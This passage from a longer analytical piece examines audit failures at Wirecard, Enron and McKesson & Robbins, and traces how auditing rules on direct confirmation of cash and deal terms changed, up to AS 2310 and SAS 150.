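On 18 June, before KPMG could finish, Wirecard announced that EY had found signs of false balance confirmations from the trustee or its banks and lacked sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion of cash. The two Philippine banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands, said that Wirecard was not their client and that the documents were forgeries. The country's central bank said the money had never entered the Philippine financial system.

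Bank employees seem to have been involved. The Bank of the Philippine Islands suspended an assistant manager whose signature was on one of the documents, and BDO said that one of its marketing officers appeared to have fabricated a certificate. A document from an employee didn't show that the bank itself had confirmed the money, so KPMG was right to want an answer from head office as well as from a branch.

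The forgers responded to KPMG's investigation with more documents in the banks' names. The confirmations of 16 and 17 March are dated more than four months into the inquiry, and Kurier reports that every financial document about the missing accounts turned out to be forged. EY had given clean opinions on Wirecard's financial statements for 2014 to 2018, but it refused to certify those for 2019.

### What EY's files showed

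In March 2021 a committee of the German parliament appointed a team to examine EY's audit files. Martin Wambach of the accounting firm Rödl & Partner led the team, whose work became known as the Wambach report. The investigators had one month and concentrated on the audits for 2014 to 2016. They read the files on five sealed laptops in EY's Berlin office, on weekdays between 8 am and 6 pm, after handing in their phones at reception.

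The team followed the professional maxim "not documented, not done", so they treated any step EY had not recorded as not taken. This was harsh on EY, but it protected the investigators from explanations that EY might have thought up after the collapse. Rödl & Partner also made clear that they had not checked whether the files were complete and were not judging any audit as a whole. EY had supplied the evidence for a review of its own conduct. It had little reason to invent gaps in the files, so the gaps are fairly convincing, but anything in its favour needs more caution.

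The investigators credited EY with studying the third-party business in depth. But according to an April 2021 summary in the Financial Times, they criticised EY for missing indicators of fraud, not fully following professional standards and relying on executives' verbal assurances on key questions.

EY came close to qualifying its opinion on Wirecard's 2016 accounts. A whistleblower had made allegations in the late summer of 2016, which EY's forensic team investigated in Project Ring. FINANCE's *EY muss Einsicht in Wirecard-Akten gewähren* reports that in March 2017 EY told Wirecard's finance chief that the company had not properly documented certain revenues from 2015 and 2016. At the end of the month EY threatened to qualify its opinion, which would have been a public warning to investors, but a few days later it issued a clean one. Wirecard's insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, went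 to court partly to find out what had changed.

EY's main defence is that it was the victim of an elaborate deception. In June 2020 it described an international fraud involving several parties and argued that even very thorough audits may not uncover such collusion. This argument is partly persuasive for the spring of 2020. Someone had produced false letters from two real banks, apparently with help from inside them, and few audit procedures are designed to detect that.

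The defence is weaker for 2016 to 2018. If the Financial Times was right about OCBC, EY never sent the bank a confirmation request, so the fraudsters needed only a trustee willing to sign false letters, not an accomplice at the bank or a forged reply. Even if EY was deceived about the partners and the merchants, it could still have discovered that the money was missing.

EY has also cited bank secrecy. OCBC's customer was the trustee, so Wirecard could not give the usual permission for the bank to reply. But the trustee could have, and EY could have insisted on it before signing. A refusal would have left an obvious gap in the evidence for one of the largest items on the balance sheet. The March 2020 confirmations also weaken EY's argument. They came from banks where the accounts were again in a trustee's name, so EY and KPMG evidently thought a bank could answer questions about such accounts.

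Germany's audit regulator, the Abschlussprüferaufsichtsstelle (APAS), punished EY in April 2023 for breaches of duty in its Wirecard audits. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and others that the law classes as of public interest. EY could keep its existing clients. APAS also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000.

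### The claims against EY

Shareholders have pursued EY mainly because it can pay, whereas Wirecard and its former chief executive, Markus Braun, had little money left. By February 2025, almost 8,700 investors had sued for damages and another 19,000 had registered claims without suing, with up to €8.5 billion at stake, according to *Keine Ansprüche gegen EY* by the broadcaster ARD's tagesschau.

The investors wanted to include EY in a model case, a German procedure in which one lawsuit settles questions that thousands of others share. The Bavarian Supreme Court refused in February 2025. The procedure covers false information given to the capital market, and the court reasoned that Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the accounts with EY's opinion attached. EY denied owing damages in any form of lawsuit, according to *Wirecard-Musterverfahren*, a report by the Bavarian broadcaster BR.

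Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the decision in October 2026. dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal* reports that the model claimant and 1,076 other parties had appealed and lost. The ruling settled which procedure investors can use but not whether EY owes them anything, and they can still sue EY individually.

Those suits will be hard to win. *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), a statement by the claimants' lawyers, Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach, reports that the court indicated EY would be liable only for intentional harm contrary to public policy. Careless reliance on a trustee's letters would presumably not meet that test. The firm calls the evidence against EY overwhelming and hopes to conclude all the cases in 2027, but it represents the claimants, and no court has yet agreed with it. It welcomed the ruling because thousands of suspended lawsuits can now resume. Investors who only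 registered a claim have three months to file suit, according to the statement.

The model case against Braun and other former Wirecard figures continues, though it slowed in 2026. Its new presiding judge, Reinhard Röttle, was Munich's general public prosecutor until January, with authority over the prosecutors who investigated Wirecard. In May, dpa-AFX's *Befangenheitsanträge abgelehnt* reported that the court had rejected motions to remove him for bias but allowed an appeal. Until the appeal is settled, the court can take only urgent steps.

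Jaffé initially had more success against EY. In November 2022 the regional court in Stuttgart ordered EY to let him see its working papers from the Wirecard audits, answer questions about the 2016 accounts and preserve the files. EY had argued that the law protected its internal papers, although it had already given them to the parliamentary committee. The court held that an auditor must account for its work to its client, a duty that Jaffé could now enforce for the insolvent company. EY said it would appeal. The case did not settle whether EY owed damages.

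### The Munich trial

Braun has been on trial in Munich since December 2022, alongside Wirecard's former chief accountant and Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran its business in Dubai. The central charge is that Braun and accomplices inside and outside the company invented revenue and profit for years to obtain bank loans that kept a loss-making business running. dpa-AFX's *Terminprobleme* (2026) reports that prosecutors put the damage at €3 billion. The judges have been using a figure of at least €747 million for sentencing.

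Bellenhaus is the prosecution's main witness and has confirmed the central allegations. He is also a defendant and, like Parmalat's executives, has a motive to spread the blame. Braun agrees that there was a huge fraud at Wirecard but denies taking part in it or knowing about it. He says the third-party business was real and that a group around Jan Marsalek, a former board member who fled in 2020, diverted its profits.

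This dispute matters for Braun's guilt and for the December 2019 records, whose 200 million transactions were invented if the business never existed, though some may have been real if Braun is right. Either way, the €1.9 billion was not in the Philippine accounts, and the letters confirming it were false.

The judges have been openly sceptical of Braun. In September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said that the trial had produced no indication that the third-party business existed or that anyone had diverted its profits, dpa reported. He also warned the defendants that if the court convicted them, it might confiscate their gains, including almost €39 million from Braun. These remarks suggest that the court is leaning towards conviction, but they are not a verdict.

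By 1 December 2026 the trial had reached its 297th day. Födisch said that a decision before Christmas was unlikely because two defence lawyers had other commitments, and that he wanted to finish before building work started in the courtroom in the second half of January. Two days later, dpa-AFX's *Wirecard* (2026) gave 14 January 2027 as the planned verdict date.

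## Enron: real transactions with hidden terms

The partnerships Enron dealt with existed, and banks such as Barclays and Merrill Lynch had put real money into its deals. Enron's collapse did not depend on forged bank confirmations. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, said it did not know of a side agreement, meaning terms the parties agreed on but left out of the contracts they showed the auditor. Such terms can turn an investment or a sale into a loan without changing any amount a bank would confirm.

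Enron was the seventh-largest American company by revenue before it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Much of what the public knows about its partnerships comes from the *Report of Investigation* (2002) by Powers, Troubh and Winokur, three Enron board members. People usually call it the Powers report after the committee's chairman, a law school dean who joined the board in October 2001 to lead the inquiry. The committee's lawyers reviewed more than 430,000 pages and interviewed more than 65 people, but the committee could not compel anyone to talk, and several of the people who knew most declined to.

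### The 3% rule

Enron needed money for power plants, pipelines and other projects that would take years to pay off. Borrowing more would have threatened its credit rating, which its trading business depended on. Enron therefore placed many investments in special purpose entities, separate companies set up for a narrow task. If an entity counted as independent, Enron could leave the entity's debts off its own balance sheet.

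An entity counted as independent only if an outside owner controlled it and outsiders supplied equity worth at least 3% of its assets. Equity is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before the lenders lose anything. The outsiders' equity had to stay at risk throughout the deal, so it did not count if somebody had guaranteed it. The SEC's staff treated 3% as a minimum that might be too low for some entities.

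Suppose an entity buys $100 million of assets with $97 million of loans and $3 million from an outside investor. If the assets lose $2 million, the investor bears the loss, unless the sponsoring company has privately promised to reimburse the investor. In that case, the company bears the loss and the investor is really a lender. The entity's bank would confirm the same $3 million deposit either way.

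### Chewco

In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, set up an investment partnership called JEDI. Enron put in $250 million of its own stock and CalPERS $250 million in cash. Because they controlled it jointly, Enron kept JEDI's debts off its balance sheet. Four years later Enron wanted CalPERS to join a bigger partnership and agreed to buy CalPERS's share of JEDI for $383 million. Enron then needed a new partner, or it would have to add JEDI to its own accounts.

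The new partner was Chewco, named after Chewbacca from *Star Wars*. Its manager was Michael Kopper, an Enron employee who worked for the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. Enron and Kopper looked for outside investors and failed to find any. At the end of 1997 they financed Chewco as follows:

| Source of money | Amount | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Barclays | $240 million | A loan, guaranteed by Enron |
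| JEDI | $132 million | An advance from the partnership that Chewco was joining |
| Barclays, through two companies called Big River and Little River | $11.4 million | Presented as outside equity |
| Kopper | About $125,000 | Equity, partly transferred to his domestic partner, William Dodson |

The total was about $383.5 million, so Chewco needed about $11.5 million of outside equity. On paper it just reached that figure if Kopper's money counted, which was doubtful because he worked for Enron.

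The larger problem was the $11.4 million, which Barclays wanted to treat as a loan and Enron and Chewco wanted to treat as equity. The parties called the documents "certificates" and "funding agreements" and replaced "interest" with "yield". Powers and colleagues note that paperwork allowing both treatments was not unusual at the time, so the labels alone might not have disqualified Chewco.

But Barclays also required Big River and Little River to put $6.6 million of cash into reserve accounts and pledge the accounts to the bank as security. The cash came from JEDI, which had just sold an energy company and owed Chewco $16.6 million of the proceeds. In a letter dated 30 December 1997, Enron and Chewco agreed that Chewco could use part of that money to fund the reserves. JEDI wired the $6.6 million to Barclays the same day.

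Barclays therefore had at most $4.8 million at risk, or about 1.3% of Chewco's capital, so Chewco failed the 3% test from the start. Enron should have included Chewco's debts in its own accounts, and JEDI's too, because it could leave JEDI's out only if its partner in JEDI was independent.

Enron announced the correction on 8 November 2001. The table shows the effect of Chewco and JEDI alone:

| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction | Debt added at year-end |
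|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million | $711 million |
| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $153 million | $685 million |
| 2000 | $979 million | $91 million | $628 million |

The reductions in income add up to $405 million. A separate error involving LJM1, a partnership that Fastow ran, brought the total for the four years to $508 million.

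It is hard to see why Enron let this happen, since another $6.6 million of genuine outside money might have kept more than $700 million of debt off its balance sheet in 1997. The Powers committee could not tell whether the people involved were careless or put their own interests first. Kopper and Dodson received more than $10 million when Enron bought out Chewco in 2001.

### What Andersen knew

Thomas Bauer, the Andersen partner who reviewed Chewco, testified at a February 2002 hearing that Ben Glisan, the Enron employee in charge of the deal's accounting, had assured him Chewco would pass both tests (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The Financial Collapse of Enron*, 2002). Bauer said Glisan told him that a large independent bank would supply much of the equity and wealthy individuals the rest.

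Bauer asked for all of Enron's documents on the deal. He received board minutes, the $132 million loan agreement between JEDI and Chewco, Enron's guarantee of the Barclays loan and JEDI's amended partnership agreement. Enron and JEDI also signed letters stating that they had given Andersen all the relevant records. These letters came from the companies whose claims Andersen was checking, so they could not reveal missing records.

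Bauer also asked for documents about how Chewco was formed. Glisan told him that Enron did not have them and could not get them, because Chewco was an independent company with its own lawyers. Bauer found this normal. But the Powers report states that Enron's own law firm, Vinson & Elkins, had drawn up the formation papers, and that for most of Chewco's life an Enron employee did its paperwork during Enron's working hours.

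Andersen sent Chewco's representative a confirmation request about the loan agreement with JEDI and received a reply. The agreement was real, so the reply may well have been accurate. The letter of 30 December, however, amended that agreement, and Bauer testified that the same people signed both on the same day. Andersen had contacted the other party to the contract, as an auditor should, but that party was managed by an Enron employee who knew the missing terms.

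Andersen first saw the letter on 2 November 2001, after press reports had led Enron's board to ask about Chewco. The Los Angeles Times' *Enron Kept Crucial Information From Auditors, Memo Discloses* uses Bauer's internal memo to describe the meetings that followed. Enron's lawyers and executives tried to play down the letter and insisted they had never had it. Andersen's staff helped them search the documents in the room and promptly found it. By the end of the second day, the Enron team conceded that the letter made a critical difference.

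Bauer testified that he would never have approved Chewco's accounting treatment if he had seen the letter in 1997. He and his firm had an interest in saying so, but other evidence supports his account. The Powers committee found some evidence that in 2001 Enron described a payment in the Chewco buyout as unspecified "breakage costs" because that wording was less likely to attract Andersen's attention.

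Andersen's 1997 working papers show that it knew JEDI had distributed $16.6 million to Chewco and that it had traced the payments to JEDI's records. About $6.6 million of this went to Barclays, the bank that was supposedly risking its own money, and another $7 million went back to Enron as part of a fee for guaranteeing Chewco's loan. An auditor who traced the money to Barclays would have had good reason to ask why the bank was receiving it. The Powers committee could not establish how far Andersen traced it.

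The committee criticized Andersen more broadly for helping to design the structures it was auditing. Andersen earned $5.7 million for its advice on the LJM and Chewco deals, on top of its regular audit fees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 later addressed this kind of conflict of interest. The committee also cited a February 2001 Andersen email that suggested concern about how Enron disclosed its deals with Fastow's partnerships. A week later, Bauer's colleague in charge of the Enron audit told the board's audit committee that Andersen had reviewed the required disclosures for adequacy and would issue a clean opinion.

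Andersen's spokesman rejected the report, calling its conclusions "extremely self-serving" in the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron* and pointing out that Enron's board had chosen the committee. This was a fair warning about the committee's motives, because one member, Herbert Winokur, had been a director since 1985 and had chaired the board's finance committee, although only the other two members wrote the passages judging the board. The spokesman also said that the committee had rebuffed Andersen's offers of information, but the committee said that Andersen had shown it only some working papers and had refused to let it interview staff.

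The two sides' main claims are compatible. Enron probably hid the Chewco letter, and the Powers report does not contradict Andersen on this. But hiding the letter would not explain Andersen's other mistakes. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that the firm had simply been wrong in 1999 to conclude that LJM1's entity passed the tests for independence.

Andersen also approved the Raptors, entities that were supposed to protect Enron against losses on its investments. Their main asset was Enron's own stock, or contracts to receive it, so they could not pay if the stock fell along with the investments. Enron used them to report $532 million of its $650 million in pre-tax earnings for the second half of 2000. Andersen had helped to structure these deals and needed to judge them more sceptically, and another confirmation letter would not have been a substitute for that judgment.

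### The Nigerian barges

Chewco's hidden terms were in writing, but prosecutors alleged that the decisive term in another Enron deal was a promise made over the telephone.

In December 1999 Enron was trying to meet its profit forecast for the year. It had failed to find an energy company to buy its interest in three power-generating barges off Nigeria, so it turned to the investment bank Merrill Lynch. The SEC alleged in a 2003 complaint that the price was $28 million and that Merrill paid $7 million of it in cash. Enron lent the other $21 million on terms that did not oblige Merrill itself to repay it. Enron recorded about $12 million of profit on the sale.

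The government argued that Merrill could not lose money on the deal. Judge Jolly's appeal court opinion in *United States v. Brown* (2006) describes an alleged promise that Enron would pay a $250,000 fee and a return of 15% a year, and would buy back Merrill's interest in the barges within six months if nobody else bought it. If so, Merrill had lent Enron $7 million rather than bought the barges, and a loan produces no profit for the borrower.

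According to prosecution witnesses, Fastow made the promise on a call with Daniel Bayly, the head of investment banking at Merrill, on 23 December. An early draft of the contract mentioned the buyback, but somebody struck the passage from the next draft, and the version that Fastow and the Merrill banker James Brown signed did not contain it. The SEC alleged that Fastow had explained that Merrill could not have the promise in writing because a written guarantee would have stopped Enron from recording the gain.

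Merrill got its money back on schedule on 29 June 2000, when LJM2, another of Fastow's partnerships, paid it $7,525,000. At 15% a year, $7 million earns $525,000 in six months, so the price matched the alleged promise exactly. With the fee, Merrill made $775,000, or about 22% a year. In March 2001 Brown wrote in an email that Fastow had promised "to pay us back no matter what".

In a May 2000 email quoted by the SEC, Enron staff warned that if no buyer for the barges appeared by the end of June, Enron would have to take them back. This would require "a level of damage control" with its auditor, Andersen.

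Merrill denied that there had ever been a buyback agreement, Risk.net reported in *Merrill reaches agreement with SEC over Enron*. Merrill still agreed to pay $80 million to settle the SEC's case, which also covered some energy trades. The Irish Times' *Merrill Lynch settles Enron inquiry for $85m* reported that Merrill neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing.

In the criminal case, a jury convicted Bayly, Brown, two other Merrill bankers and an Enron vice president of conspiracy and wire fraud, but acquitted an Enron accountant. In August 2006 the appeal court overturned the four bankers' convictions on those charges. It held that one of the prosecution's three theories of the crime, that the defendants had deprived Enron of its employees' honest services, did not apply to such facts. Because the jury had not indicated which theory it accepted, the verdicts could not stand. The court also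 found too little evidence against one of the bankers, William Fuhs.

The court upheld Brown's separate convictions for perjury and obstruction of justice. He challenged them again, claiming that prosecutors had withheld favourable evidence, and lost in 2011. JURIST's *Federal appeals court upholds Merrill Lynch executive conviction in Enron affair* (2011) quotes the court's explanation that the judges had earlier disagreed about whether an unenforceable oral promise could establish guilt, not about whether there was a promise.

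The reversal in 2006 is therefore weak evidence that the sale was genuine. The emails, the deleted passage and the exact repayment make some kind of promise very likely, even though the fraud convictions based on it were overturned.

### Which questions could have revealed the terms

Andersen could have written to both banks. Whether the answers helped would have depended on the questions:

| Question | Likely answer | What Andersen would have learned |
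|---|---|---|
| To Barclays: how much have you lent Chewco? | $240 million | Nothing about the equity |
| To Barclays: did you provide $11.4 million to Big River and Little River? | Yes | That the money was real, but not that it was secured |
| To Barclays: what cash, guarantees or other security do you hold for the $11.4 million? | $6.6 million in pledged accounts | That Chewco failed the 3% test |
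| To Merrill: did you pay $7 million for the barge interest? | Yes | That the payment was real, but not that it might be a loan |
| To Merrill: has anyone promised, orally or in writing, to buy the interest back or protect you from loss? | Uncertain | The promise, if whoever replied knew about it and was honest |

Barclays and Merrill could have answered the narrow questions truthfully and still left Andersen with the wrong idea of both deals. A confirmed balance is evidence of existence but not of completeness. Andersen needed to know whether Barclays held the $6.6 million. Barclays would have confirmed the $11.4 million either way, so even a letter straight from the bank would not have settled this.

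The open question to Barclays would probably have revealed the reserve accounts, since the bank had insisted on them and its staff could have found them in its own records. Barclays would have needed permission from Big River and Little River to discuss their affairs, and Kopper's partner, who owned both by then, might have refused. But Andersen could have declined to treat the $11.4 million as equity until it had an answer, and a refusal from two supposedly independent investors would have been worth investigating.

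Andersen might have been able to discover the problem without Barclays. The $6.6 million had left JEDI by wire, Enron ran JEDI, and nobody has suggested that Enron forged the record of that payment. A genuine document inside the company could therefore have exposed the problem if Andersen had known to ask for it. At Parmalat, by contrast, the company's own documents contained an invented account, so the auditor had to reach the bank to learn the truth.

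The barge promise would have been harder to uncover, even with a confirmation letter that Enron never handled. Enron had paid Merrill about $40 million in fees in 1999, so the bankers had a reason to protect Enron's accounting. Merrill could also have replied truthfully without disclosing the promise. If Andersen had asked only about agreements to repurchase the barges, a lawyer might have said there were none because a telephone promise was not an enforceable agreement.

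If a confirmation request had reached Merrill's legal department, the lawyers might also have sincerely but wrongly denied that there was a buyback agreement. Katherine Zrike, the chief lawyer for Merrill's investment bank, had warned that Enron could not record a profit if there was one. Prosecutors alleged that Bayly knew of the promise and did not tell her, and Furst, the banker who handled the Enron account, told her that Enron would only try to find another buyer.

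Merrill's internal papers were better evidence than anything its lawyers could have confirmed. According to the SEC, a document seeking approval for the deal recorded Enron's assurance that Merrill would be out of it within six months. Andersen could have asked to read the document, but Merrill had no apparent duty to show its files to a client's auditor. After LJM2 bought Merrill's interest, Andersen could also have asked Merrill for the price and calculated that it gave Merrill a return of exactly 15% a year, but by then Enron had already reported the profit.

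## Direct confirmation: the rules and their failures

American auditors have had to write to a company's customers since 1939. The rule followed a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, a drug wholesaler that had invented about a fifth of its assets. Its auditor had received forged direct confirmations of some of those assets. Until 2025, however, auditors could sometimes audit a listed company's cash without contacting its bank.

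### McKesson & Robbins

McKesson's accounts for 1937 reported more than $87 million of assets. About $19 million of this was fictitious, according to the findings of a 1940 inquiry, which the SEC (1968) reprinted. The company had invented $10 million of inventory, $9 million of debts owed by customers and $75,000 in the bank. Price Waterhouse had audited the president's businesses for 14 years.

McKesson's president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, a convicted fraudster. His three brothers helped him, also under false names. Two worked at McKesson, one as assistant treasurer and the other as head of shipping, receiving and warehousing. The third ran the offices, mailing addresses and bank accounts of the dummy firms that McKesson pretended to trade with, so any letter sent to those firms went to him.

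From mid-1935, McKesson claimed to buy crude drugs from five Canadian suppliers, which kept the goods in their own warehouses. A sales agent, W.W. Smith & Company, supposedly sold the drugs to customers abroad. A Montreal banking firm, Manning & Company, supposedly paid the suppliers and collected the customers' money. The suppliers, the agent and the bank were inventions or fronts. The customers were real companies, but they had never done this kind of business with McKesson.

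Before 1931 the fraud needed real money. McKesson paid cash for goods that did not exist, and much of the cash came back disguised as payments from customers. Over the life of the scheme about $24.8 million left the company and all but $2.9 million returned. Manning, a fake bank, made it unnecessary to move real cash, because its statements could record payments that nobody had made.

The American Institute of Accountants (1939), the profession's national body, summarised the auditors' testimony in a confidential letter to its members. Price Waterhouse had seen the contract with the sales agent, a guarantee from the agent's supposed parent company in Liverpool, a credit report on that parent, invoices and shipping papers, all of them false. It had also received letters from the five Canadian suppliers, mailed directly to its offices, that falsely confirmed how much of McKesson's stock they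 held.

The suppliers' letters met the main test of a direct confirmation because they reached the auditor without passing through McKesson, but they were worthless because the fraudsters controlled the suppliers. The SEC drew the same lesson from the confirmation of McKesson's bank balance. It wanted auditors to use "completely independent methods" to establish the reliability of a company's agents when the agents handle business the auditor does not see and the auditor knows them only from that one audit.

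The customers were the one group in the scheme that Coster did not control, and Price Waterhouse did not write to them. The auditors raised the possibility with Coster, who asked them not to. According to the American Institute of Accountants, the auditors thought letters unnecessary because the customers appeared to pay promptly and the sales agent had guaranteed the debts against losses of up to $900,000. Both reasons rested on forged documents. More than 700 customer balances from the drug sales were outstanding at the end of 1937, and a letter to almost any of those companies could have led it to deny the debt.

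Price Waterhouse argued that an ordinary audit could not be expected to uncover a conspiracy led by the company's president, and that such cases were too rare to justify the cost of looking for them. The 1937 audit had already taken 21,000 hours, but about 97% of that time went to parts of the business where there was no fraud, leaving roughly 600 hours for the two units where there was.

The SEC accepted that the audit had largely followed the accepted practice of the time. It blamed the failure on a lack of vigilance and the absence of outside checks. It did not think more hours would have helped much, since the same staff examining every transaction would mostly have seen more fake documents. This is the strongest part of the SEC's case. Checking whether the stock existed and asking a few dozen customers about their debts would have taken little time compared with a 21,000-hour audit,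 and Coster could not have prepared for either check by printing more invoices.

The profession changed its rules within a year. A statement of October 1939, collected in the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948), made it accepted practice for auditors to attend the company's stock count and to write to customers to confirm their debts, wherever these checks were "practicable and reasonable" and the amounts were large enough to matter. Auditors could accept a written confirmation for stock in an outsider's warehouse. If that stock was a large part of the company's assets, they also had to make further inquiries, a requirement that would have covered McKesson's Canadian suppliers.

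The Institute maintained that existing methods had proved sufficient "with very few exceptions" and warned that the new checks would cost businesses more. Its first version, in May 1939, also told auditors to disclose any audit in which they had skipped the new checks. The September version relaxed this requirement because readers had taken such disclosures as warnings that auditors had not intended. According to the PCAOB, the profession brought back the disclosure for unconfirmed customer debts in 1942 and kept it until the early 1970s.

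### The long wait for a rule on cash

The 1939 statement did not require auditors to confirm cash. The SEC had found that many accountants already relied too heavily on verifying cash, so other gaps were more urgent. The rules on cash remained loose for decades. Under the PCAOB's previous standard, an auditor who judged the risk to be low could inspect bank statements supplied by the client instead of asking the bank.

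The PCAOB first proposed to change this in 2010. A board member who supported the proposal argued in the PCAOB's *Statement on Proposed Auditing Standard Related to Confirmation* that fictitious bank accounts had been "the lynchpin of several notorious frauds". Critics replied that the draft was too prescriptive and would produce many more requests without better evidence. The PCAOB did not adopt the draft, but it tried again in December 2022, received 46 comment letters and adopted the present AS 2310 in September 2023. The SEC approved the standard that December. It applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025, so companies with calendar-year accounts were first audited under it for 2025.

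The auditor must now either confirm cash held by third parties or read the third party's own records directly. The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents audit firms, had objected to the draft requirement because it applied regardless of the assessed risk and gave auditors no way to show that confirming cash was unnecessary in a particular case. Another commenter complained that the PCAOB was treating cash as though it always carried a heightened risk of fraud. The PCAOB replied that the requirement applies where cash is a significant account, which means the auditor has identified a risk of material misstatement in it.

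The objection is partly right for a company with a small, well-controlled bank account. But auditors judge risk partly from what they already know about a client, and a successful fraudster controls much of that information. An auditor who believes forged bank statements may well conclude that the cash is low-risk and there is no need to write to the bank. A rule that let auditors skip confirmation when they judged the risk to be low would therefore exempt some of the cases where confirmation is most needed.

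The requirement was also less of a change than the objections implied. PCAOB staff reviewed the audit manuals of the six global accounting networks and found that some already required auditors to confirm cash, while others only suggested it. Some smaller firms' manuals treated it as something to consider, and others did not mention it. The PCAOB expected the overall costs and benefits to be modest, particularly at firms that already followed parts of the new standard.

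The rule for customer debts is still less strict. If an auditor's experience with a company or with similar ones suggests that its customers will not reply, the auditor can record this and use documents the company received from outside parties, such as shipping papers or signed contracts. Cash has no equivalent exception. The distinction seems reasonable, because banks routinely answer auditors and a company's customers have little reason to.

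AS 2310 also partly addresses the problem of the Canadian suppliers. The auditor must choose someone who knows the facts, and must consider any sign that the person has a motive to give a false answer. If there is no suitable person to ask, the auditor must use other evidence. But the PCAOB limits this duty to information the auditor is aware of. Price Waterhouse did not know that the suppliers belonged to Coster's brother, so this rule could have helped only if the firm had investigated them first.

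### Requests that need no answer

There are two main kinds of confirmation request. A positive request asks for a reply in every case, while a negative request asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees with the stated figure, so the auditor treats silence as a sign that the figure is right. Auditors have mostly used negative requests for large numbers of similar accounts, such as bank customers' deposits.

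Silence is poor evidence because the recipient may have checked the figure and agreed with it, thrown the letter away, or never received it. Electronic communication has made the problem worse. The PCAOB notes that many banks and other companies now advise customers not to answer unexpected messages about their accounts, in case they come from criminals seeking personal information. A cautious customer may therefore ignore a genuine request even if the balance is wrong.

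The earlier example of 10,000 balances, of which 200 are false, shows how little an auditor may learn from silence. Suppose, again using invented rates, that 20% of the people who receive a false figure notice the error and object, and that nobody objects to a true one. The auditor hears nothing about 160 false balances and 9,800 true ones, so silence lowers the chance that a balance is false only from 2% to about 1.6%. If fear of fraudulent emails cuts the share who object to 5%, the chance falls only to 1.9%.

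A positive request can have the same problem. If the request states the figure, and the 80% who fail to notice an error sign it anyway, a signed reply also leaves a 1.6% chance that the balance is false. But the auditor can at least see who has not answered and follow up. With a blank form, recipients can't simply sign without looking. If only 5% of the recipients with false balances then returned the company's figure, a confirmed balance would have about a 0.1% chance of being false.

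Negative requests work better across a group of customers than for any one customer. If a company has overstated the balances of 50 real customers, and each independently has a 20% chance of objecting, the auditor is almost certain to hear from at least one. Even if each has only a 5% chance, the auditor has about a 92% chance of hearing from one or more. But a dishonest manager can explain away a single objection, and invented customers never object.

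The PCAOB no longer lets an auditor rely on negative confirmation requests alone. The auditor may use them to supplement other tests, for example where the risk is low and the auditor has tested the company's controls, where there are many small and similar balances, or where the auditor has good reason to expect few disagreements. Every firm whose manual the PCAOB's staff reviewed needed to revise it to rule out relying on negative requests alone.

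### When no reply comes

An auditor who follows up on a confirmation request and still gets no reply must look for other evidence and reconsider the risk of fraud. For money owed by a customer, the PCAOB's examples of other evidence include later payments, shipping documents and purchase orders.

Price Waterhouse had looked at much the same evidence in 1937. According to the American Institute of Accountants, the firm compared customers' balances with later collections and examined invoices and shipping papers, all of which were false or forged. An auditor who inspects such documents when a confirmation request goes unanswered can therefore face the same risk of forgery that confirmation was meant to reduce.

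At McKesson, later payments appeared only in Manning's statements. They are better evidence today if they arrive in an account that a real bank has confirmed. Even then, the auditor has to find out who paid, because the company may have sent the money out before receiving it back, as McKesson did under its earlier method.

The PCAOB requires a confirmation to be a written reply, on paper or electronic, sent directly to the auditor. One commenter suggested that a video recording of a call with someone at a bank should be as reliable as a written answer from the bank. The PCAOB refused to treat the recording as a confirmation, though the auditor can still weigh it when deciding how much other evidence to collect. A written reply gives the auditor an address to check and may come from the department that keeps the records, but it is not always harder to fake than a video.

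The PCAOB took a similarly broad view of disagreements, counting any difference from the company's information, even if the auditor had not asked about it. So if a bank confirms a cash balance and also mentions a loan that the company has left out, the auditor has to deal with the loan. A commenter had wanted to count only differences in the information the auditor had asked about.

### Confirming the terms of a deal

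Confirming the payment for Enron's Nigerian barges would not have revealed that the sale might really be a loan. Under AS 2310, when a complex or unusual transaction carries a significant risk of misstatement, the auditor should also consider confirming the terms that create the risk. The PCAOB's examples include undisclosed side agreements, written or oral, and "bill and hold" sales, in which a company records a sale but keeps the goods.

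This is weaker than the rule on cash, because an auditor can consider writing to the other party and decide against it. The example about side agreements also applies only where the auditor has reason to believe one may exist. Enron's staff had assured Andersen that the Chewco deal met the accounting tests, so a complacent auditor could have concluded there was nothing to ask about.

A separate note in the standard gives auditors a reason to ask about side agreements even when they don't suspect a particular deal. They must presume a risk of fraud in how the company records revenue in every audit, and one possible response is to ask customers to confirm the terms of their contracts and the absence of side agreements. This works only if the customer knows the terms and is willing to disclose them.

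If the other party doesn't answer, the PCAOB suggests inspecting the signed contract and its amendments. That would not have worked well at Enron, because the company withheld the amendment that disqualified Chewco, and the alleged promise to Merrill Lynch was not in the signed contract. When a term is hidden from the auditor, the other party's answer may be the only evidence of it available.

### Private companies and the international standard

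The PCAOB's rules apply to audits of listed companies. A board of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the successor to the Institute that wrote the 1939 statement, sets the standards for auditing most other American companies. In February 2025 the board proposed its own requirement to confirm cash. It approved the final text on 14 May 2026, according to the AICPA (2026), and issued it in July as SAS 150. The rule applies to audits for periods ending on or after 15 December 2028, though auditors may adopt it sooner, as the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA updates audit standards related to external confirmations* reports. Private companies will get a cash rule about three and a half years after listed ones.

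SAS 150 is more flexible than AS 2310 because it requires auditors to confirm cash "unless certain conditions exist". The draft would have excused an auditor when the outside party's policy or practice was to refuse confirmation requests. RSM (2025), an accounting firm that specialises in mid-sized businesses, supported the exception but asked the board to explain how an auditor could tell a genuine policy from an unwillingness to answer. It suggested checking whether the party had published the policy, applied it consistently, or faced legal limits on what it could disclose.

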